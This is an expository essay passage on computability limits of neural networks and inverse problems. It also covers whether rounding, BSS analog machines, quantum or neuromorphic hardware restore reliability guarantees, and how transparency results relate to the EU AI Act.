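Boche, Fono and Kutyniok built on work by three other mathematicians. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, had already shown that a good network can exist although no algorithm can train it. For every whole number K ≥ 3 and every number L, they constructed a class of inverse problems with these properties:

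- Accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can train one to K correct digits for every problem in the class. A randomised algorithm cannot do so with probability above 1/2 either.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but there is no upper limit on the training data it may need.
- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with only L training samples.

In the slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, Colbrook gives a numerical example with a 19 × 20 matrix and 8,000 training samples. For K = 1, a trained network had an error of 0.30 and a specially constructed one had 0.26, so neither reached the target of 0.1, even with more precise inputs. For K = 6, the errors were 0.000003 and 0.0000015, just above the target of 0.000001, though few users would notice errors that small.

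The two theorems differ mainly in how the algorithm receives its input. In Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's setting, it reads increasingly accurate approximations of the matrix and must produce its output after finitely many of them. This limits the information available to the algorithm, so more computing power does not remove the limit. Their preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), notes that the limit holds even for a randomised machine that can solve the halting problem.

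Boche, Fono and Kutyniok consider only deterministic Turing machines and computable inputs, but they rule out even the weak Banach-Mazur form of computability, and therefore any algorithm that can read the program generating each input. They acknowledge that the earlier proofs already exclude ordinary computability on such inputs and present their theorem as a supplement, so credit for the basic discovery belongs to Colbrook, Antun and Hansen.

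In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) proved a related result for classification. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks exist.

### Classifiers, training and warning lights

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues distinguish two kinds of algorithmic failure in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024). In a Type 1 failure, no algorithm solves the problem. In a Type 2 failure, no learning algorithm can find a solver from data for every instance, even where a computable solver exists.

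Classification can suffer from Type 1 failure. A class is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every input that belongs to it after finitely many steps, though it may run forever on other inputs. A classifier is computable exactly when all its classes are semi-decidable. If they are, the classifier can be computed by running the algorithms for all the classes in parallel until one confirms the input. Conversely, an algorithm that computes the classifier also confirms membership of each class.

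If the allowed inputs form a connected region, such as all points inside a cube, only a classifier that puts everything in one class is computable. Any other classifier has a decision boundary inside the region, and the algorithm may never finish on an input that lies exactly on that boundary. If instead there is a gap between the classes, with one covering the interval from 0 to 1 and the other the interval from 2 to 3, comparing the input with 1.5 always works.

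The preprint also states that a classifier is never computable when two of its classes are at distance zero. This is too strong, because the problem comes from allowed inputs on the boundary, and classes at distance zero need not have any. Suppose the classes are 0 < x < 1 and 1 < x < 2, and x = 1 is not an allowed input. The distance between the classes is zero, but a program that compares x with 1 always finishes, because x never equals 1.

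The Type 2 result concerns training. It applies to any fixed architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer and any fixed number of training examples. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm, there is a network with computable weights whose function the algorithm cannot recover exactly, no matter which examples it is given. But few users need exact recovery. The theorem is about error in the weights, and two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They also prove that learning becomes possible under looser demands.

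In *Computability of Optimizers*, Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) reach a similar conclusion about minimising the training loss. For a certain shallow ReLU network, no algorithm can approximate the best weights for every dataset. This result also leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the function that the best network computes.

If errors are unavoidable, it would still help to detect them. Suppose g is a computable approximation to the correct function f. A detector would determine, for every input, whether g is right, meaning within ε of f. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues show that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which inputs g gets right. On an interval, this is possible only if g is right everywhere or wrong everywhere, so the detector would be useless because it would give the same answer for every input.

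They relate this to a hope they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel, that machines will recognise when they cannot solve a task and ask a person for help. They conclude that digital hardware cannot provide this in certain scenarios. Their own example shows that a partial check is still possible. If f(x), the sign of x, is approximated by (2/π) · arctan(1000x), the error is below 0.1 whenever x is further than about 0.0063 from zero. An algorithm can confirm this for every such input and ask for help with the rest. It will raise some false alarms close to the threshold, but it never approves a wrong answer. A cautious detector like this may be all that a robot needs, even though the theorem rules out a perfect one.

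The same kind of jump appears elsewhere in numerical mathematics. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) show in *Turing meets Moore-Penrose* that no general algorithm approximates the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. For a matrix with the single entry t, the pseudoinverse is 1/t if t ≠ 0 and 0 if t = 0, so computing it requires testing whether t equals 0. Boche, Pohl, Poor and colleagues (2026) extend this work to equations that combine differential equations with algebraic constraints, in *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions*.

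### What follows for real systems

The University of Cambridge announced Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's theorem under the title *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* and wrote that AI "generally suffers from inherent limitations". That claim is much broader than the theorem, which concerns particular classes of inverse problems.

Kutyniok's 2025 column presents the limits of digital hardware as part of the general question of whether AI can be reliable. This is justified for guarantees, but the evidence that these limits explain the failures people see today is weak. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok say that their barrier "may not be connected to today's instabilities". In a 2020 competition for faster MRI, for example, one network drew a blood vessel that did not exist. In their report, which Colbrook's slides reproduce, the organisers suggest that surgical staples in the patient may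 have been responsible, an explanation that does not require computability theory.

All these results describe the worst case. In the example with A = (1, 1 + t), an algorithm that receives t to 15 decimal places may fail only if t is within about 10⁻¹⁵ of zero. The theorem gives no estimate of how often real problems come that close to a jump.

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok reply in part that the barrier also appears in well-conditioned problems, where small changes in the input should have small effects. They prove this with a lower bound of 1/10 on the error. But their condition number measures the distance between the nearest members of two solution sets. At t = 0, the solution set contains every mixture, so it lies close to the solutions on either side. The problem therefore counts as well-conditioned, even though the answer still jumps for a user who needs a single image.

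It is also doubtful whether missing the exact minimiser matters near a jump. For t = 0.001, the compromise (0.45, 0.45) satisfies the constraint, and the sum of its entries, which basis pursuit minimises, is only 0.1% above the minimum. The exact minimiser is also no more likely to be the true image. The images (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) produce measurements that differ by 0.0009, far less than the permitted deviation of 0.1. The measurements therefore barely distinguish the two images, and no computer can recover the missing information.

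Real scanners can be designed to avoid this situation. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen show that accurate and stable networks are computable when A satisfies a version of the null space property, which ensures that two different sparse images never produce nearly the same measurements. Their algorithm then builds a network whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, down to a level set by the noise and by how far the image is from sparse. With suitable random sampling, MRI-type measurements have this property with high probability. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), by imaging researchers, concludes from this work that reconstruction networks "can and cannot be computed under different conditions". A manufacturer who wants a guarantee therefore has to prove something about the particular scanner, because no training algorithm can give one for every possible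 scanner.

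## Can rounding, looser demands or analog hardware restore the guarantees?

Kutyniok and her co-authors have also looked for ways to get around the limits of digital computers without restricting themselves to one particular scanner. The options are to accept a small error, round all the numbers, or switch to a machine that handles real numbers exactly.

### Accepting a small error

The negative result on learning concerned exact recovery of a network from examples. In the same 2024 paper on classification and learning, Boche and colleagues show that approximate recovery is possible. For any fixed architecture, number of examples and tolerance ε, there is an algorithm that takes any dataset produced by a network of that architecture and returns a network whose output is within ε of the correct one on every example.

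The proof relies on enumeration. A program can list all networks of the architecture whose weights are fractions and test each one on the examples. At least one must pass, because replacing the original weights with close enough fractions changes the outputs only slightly. The program can confirm in finite time that an error is strictly below ε, so by testing the candidates in parallel it eventually finds one that passes.

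This method is impractical for training a network, because 100 weights with only ten possible values each already give 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Fitting the examples is also a weak result, since a program that stores them in a table does it perfectly. Boche and colleagues acknowledge both points.

They also prove a theorem about new inputs. It assumes a cap on the weights and an activation function, such as the ReLU, that cannot change arbitrarily fast. The output of every network in the class then changes by at most some factor L times the change in its input. Suppose the original network and the recovered one differ by at most ε/2 at a training example. At a distance r from the example they differ by at most ε/2 + 2Lr, so the difference stays within ε up to r = ε/(4L). If the neighbourhoods of this radius around the training examples cover all the allowed inputs, the guarantee holds for every allowed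 input.

Covering them takes a lot of data. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, r is 0.0025, and 200 evenly spaced examples cover the interval from 0 to 1. If the input consists of ten such numbers, it takes at least 200¹⁰ examples, or about 10²³, and an image has far more than ten pixels. The theorem also assumes that a network of the chosen architecture produced the data without noise.

Allowing a small error does not help with classification. Classes are labeled with whole numbers, so anyone who can approximate the label with an error below 1/2 can round it to get the exact class. Approximating a classifier is therefore as hard as computing it exactly. Boche and colleagues trace the difference to the classifier's last step, which turns the network's computable scores into a class.

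### Rounding the numbers

Digital hardware uses quantization, which replaces real numbers with values from a discrete grid, instead of endless approximations of numbers like π. In the simplest version, every number keeps a fixed number of decimal places. With two places, multiplying everything by 100 gives whole numbers. A program can always tell whether two whole numbers are equal, so the obstacle behind the earlier theorems disappears.

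For networks with whole-number weights and data, Boche and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always find a network that matches every training example exactly, for instance by trying all the candidates until one fits. They also prove that for every such network there is a training set from which an algorithm recovers the network's function on all inputs.

That last theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the training set may be tailored to the network. One can prove it by numbering all the networks and using the number of the network to be learned as the first training input. The algorithm reads this number, ignores the labels, and recovers the right function without learning from the examples in the usual sense.

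The positive result on classification is similarly modest. If the inputs are whole numbers within fixed limits, there are finitely many of them, and a table listing the right class for each one counts as a program. For MNIST images with 256 shades of grey, the table would have 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, entries, and someone would have to know the right class for each. The theorem shows that a correct program is possible in this case, but it gives no guarantee for any existing classifier. If the whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, a correct program can again be impossible, since the halting problem is a question about whole numbers.

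Boche and colleagues also warn that a program cannot always check whether rounding has changed the result. Suppose a classifier should determine whether a number is above 1/3, and the hardware keeps two decimal places. The number 0.332 becomes 0.33 and stays in the right class, but 0.334 also becomes 0.33 and lands in the wrong one. To check whether the class has changed, a program must find out on which side of 1/3 the original number lies, which is the problem it could not solve in the first place. Their proposition states that if a function f is not computable, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the value of f at the rounded input is within a small ε of f(x).

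As stated, the proposition has exceptions. The paper rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going down. For example, let f be 0 up to 1/2 and 1 above it. This function is not computable, because it jumps at 1/2, but rounding never changes its value, so a check that always answers "yes" is correct. However, the rounding itself can't be computed, because no program can always tell whether a number is exactly 1/2 or slightly larger.

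How much this matters depends on whether the right answer is defined for the digital file or for the physical world. A photograph or a text reaches the network as a list of whole numbers, so if the right answer is defined for that file, there is no rounding left to verify. With a scanner or a robot, the right answer depends on a physical body or distance. Even then, rounding changes the class only for inputs close to a boundary between classes.

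### A machine that stores real numbers exactly

Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a different model of computation in 1989. A Blum-Shub-Smale (BSS) machine stores any real number exactly. In a single step it can add or multiply two numbers, or determine whether they are equal and, if not, which is larger. Its programs are flowcharts of such steps.

The exact comparison removes the difficulty caused by the jump at t = 0 in the earlier example, where A = (1, 1 + t), y = 1 and ε = 0.1. The machine checks the sign of t and returns (0.9, 0) if t is zero or negative, and (0, 0.9/(1 + t)) otherwise. Each answer is an exact minimiser.

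*Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proves that a single BSS machine can solve every real-valued basis pursuit problem of a given size, for any matrix, measurements and relaxation parameter. The proof rewrites basis pursuit as minimising a polynomial over a region described by polynomial inequalities, which an existing algorithm can solve. That algorithm may take far too many steps to be practical.

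BSS machines also have weaknesses that Turing machines lack. On each branch of its flowchart, a BSS machine can only produce a ratio of two polynomials in the input, and √x is not such a ratio. A Turing machine can approximate √x to any accuracy.

| Task | Turing machine | BSS machine |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether x = 0 | no | yes |
| Compute √x | yes, to any accuracy | no |
| Pseudoinverse of a matrix | no | yes |
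| Basis pursuit, real numbers | no | yes |
| Square-root lasso | no | no, unless it has an extra module for square roots |
| Lasso with a squared error term, real numbers | no | yes |

Basis pursuit avoids the square root because both sides of its constraint ‖Ax − y‖₂ ≤ ε can be squared. The square-root lasso minimises an expression that includes the norm, so squaring cannot remove its square root.

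The restriction to real numbers matters for medical imaging because MRI measurements are complex numbers. The size of a complex number a + bi is √(a² + b²), so for complex basis pursuit Boche, Fono and Kutyniok replace the sum of the sizes with a polynomial that stays within a chosen error γ of it on a bounded region. A BSS machine can solve the modified problem, but they give no bound on how far its solution may be from a solution of the original. In the example above, with t = 0.001, the sums for (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.899) differ by only 0.0009, so an error of 0.001 in the quantity to be minimised could move the answer from one point to the other.

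### Exact machines and inexact inputs

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen had already considered BSS machines. Their setting supplies only approximations of the matrix, so the barrier is the same as for Turing machines. A BSS machine can compare a number with zero exactly, but that is of little use when it never receives the exact value of t.

Boche and colleagues reply that this setting removes the main strength of the BSS machine. If its inputs are sequences of fractions, it behaves much like a Turing machine, so the result does not surprise them. They wanted to know what the machine can do when it receives the real numbers themselves.

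The reply describes the mathematics fairly, but Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's assumption is closer to a real scanner, whose measurements contain noise before any computer receives them. Suppose t is really −0.000001 and the device registers 0.000001. An ideal BSS machine then solves the problem exactly for the registered value and returns roughly (0, 0.9), although the correct answer for the true value is roughly (0.9, 0).

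Noise also limits the precision of analog hardware. A signal between 0 and 1 volt with about a millivolt of noise has roughly 1,000 distinguishable levels, or about ten binary digits of precision, compared with 53 for a standard double-precision number on a digital computer. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok acknowledge that no device corresponding to the BSS model exists and that it is unclear whether anyone could build one.

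They still think a problem that a BSS machine cannot solve is very unlikely to be solvable on any future analog device. Square roots and logarithms are awkward cases for this argument. A BSS machine can compute neither function, but analog circuits have long approximated both using the natural behaviour of diodes and transistors. The BSS model is too powerful in one respect and too weak in another, so results about what it can and cannot compute do not carry over directly to hardware.

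### Quantum computers

Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) conclude in *Reliable AI* that the next generation of AI requires quantum computing, "in both digital and analog forms", to overcome the theoretical limits of digital hardware.

Their own survey contains the main objection, which is that a standard quantum computer computes exactly the same functions as a Turing machine, so every non-computability result applies to it too. An ordinary computer can simulate n qubits, each of which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, by keeping track of 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, so the simulation is very slow, but it finishes given enough time and memory.

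Quantum computing offers speed. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers exponentially faster than the best known classical methods, and Grover's algorithm searches a million entries in roughly a thousand steps. But the speedup can be hard to certify. The survey discusses a quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations that is fast when the matrix has a small condition number, meaning it is not very sensitive to errors. No algorithm can compute the condition number of every matrix, so a user cannot always know in advance that the quantum method will be faster.

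The argument that the guarantees can be restored thus depends on analog machines, and the evidence for them is a set of theorems about the BSS model, which Bacho and colleagues call "entirely theoretical". The BSS model does not describe a quantum system either. Quantum computers may well be useful for AI because they are fast, but the survey does not show that reliable AI needs them.

### Neuromorphic hardware

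The analog devices closest to practical use are neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from biological nerve cells. Conventional computers use much of their time and energy moving data between memory and processor. Many neuromorphic designs avoid this by computing inside the memory. In their 2022 paper, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok cite work at IBM, Intel and Samsung as a sign that hardware that isn't purely digital may be feasible.

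A neuromorphic chip can be analog, digital or a mixture. A fully digital one, such as Intel's Loihi, has the same limits as any other digital computer, and nobody has yet shown that analog or mixed chips escape those limits. In *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) name lower energy consumption as the main present advantage of neuromorphic systems and write that an analysis of their trustworthiness "is still pending". Such an analysis would need a model that includes noise and lets a machine trade accuracy for time and energy.

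The science ministries of two German states, Bavaria and Saxony, fund research in this area through a project called Next Generation AI Computing (gAIn). The project supported both Boche and Kutyniok in their work on the 2025 paper.

### Transparency as a mathematical condition

The 2025 paper also connects the choice of hardware to the law. It starts from three principles in the debate on regulation. Algorithmic transparency requires that the factors behind an automated decision be visible to lawmakers, operators, users and the people affected. Algorithmic accountability concerns who is held responsible for harm. The right to explanation, as the paper defines it, entitles an affected person to know "the entirety of relevant factors" and how they led to the decision. Boche and colleagues focus on transparency because they regard it as the basis of the other two.

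They call an implementation transparent if running an algorithm on a given type of machine does not alter the function that the algorithm is meant to compute. On a Turing machine, this means that a program must give the same result for every description of the same input. For example, the number 1/3 can reach a computer as 0.3, 0.33, 0.333 and so on, or as 0.4, 0.34, 0.334 and so on. A program that reads the third approximation and reports whether it is above 1/3 is not transparent, because it returns "no" for the first description and "yes" for the second.

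Two theorems follow:

- A transparent algorithm for a function f exists on a Turing machine exactly when f is computable in the usual sense.
- A transparent algorithm for f exists on a BSS machine exactly when a BSS machine can compute f. Each real number has only one description there, namely itself.

Together with the earlier results, this means that no transparent algorithm on a Turing machine solves basis pursuit for all matrices of a given size, but one exists on a BSS machine for real numbers.

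The theorems follow almost immediately from the definitions. The usual definition of a computable function already requires a program that works for every description of x, which includes independence from the description. The argument therefore depends on whether the condition matches what people mean by transparency.

A ReLU network with a billion computable weights is a computable function, so it meets Boche, Fono and Kutyniok's condition even if nobody understands its decisions. They accept this and describe the condition as a minimum requirement, to which an analysis of the network must be added.

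The condition is harder to defend as a minimum. If a bank refuses a loan to anyone who earns less than 30,000 euros, every applicant can understand the rule. But if income can be any real number, the rule jumps at 30,000, so it is not computable and has no transparent implementation on a digital computer. Recording income in whole cents removes this problem, although it makes the rule no easier to see or explain.

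The condition also excludes some harmless programs. Suppose a user will accept either answer when a number is within 0.01 of a threshold. A program can then answer from one good approximation. It may give different answers for two descriptions of the same number, which violates the condition even though the user would accept both. According to the 2025 paper, its definition would need adjusting for problems where any answer close enough to a correct one will do.

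According to the paper, its conclusions may not transfer to most deep learning tasks, where the rule has to be inferred from data. In an inverse problem, by contrast, the matrix A is known and defines the right answer.

### What the EU AI Act requires

In *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) apply the same reasoning to classification and learning. They conclude that potential legal requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation "may be impossible to satisfy on digital hardware". They add that their notion of trustworthiness, which demands verifiably correct results, is rather strict, and that other notions are easier to put into practice. The paper refers to the Act's general principles but does not compare the theorems with the Act's individual articles.

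The articles require much less. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company or authority bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The timetable adopted with the Act in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

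"Main elements" is a weaker standard than all relevant factors. Article 86 does not require proof that the decision was correct, or that the program would respond identically to every description of the same real number. The bank in the example could comply by telling the applicant that the system compared their income with a limit of 30,000 euros. For a neural network, a rate-distortion explanation comes closer to meeting this standard than a theorem about computability, because it at least identifies parts of the input that were enough to produce the output.

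Other provisions are similarly flexible. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer can try to meet that standard on an ordinary digital computer by testing the system and measuring its error rate. The theorems would become a legal obstacle only if lawmakers or courts demanded guaranteed correctness for every possible input. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok think society could conceivably accept autonomous vehicles without such a guarantee if they reduce the number of accidents, though they expect disputes over liability when one crashes.
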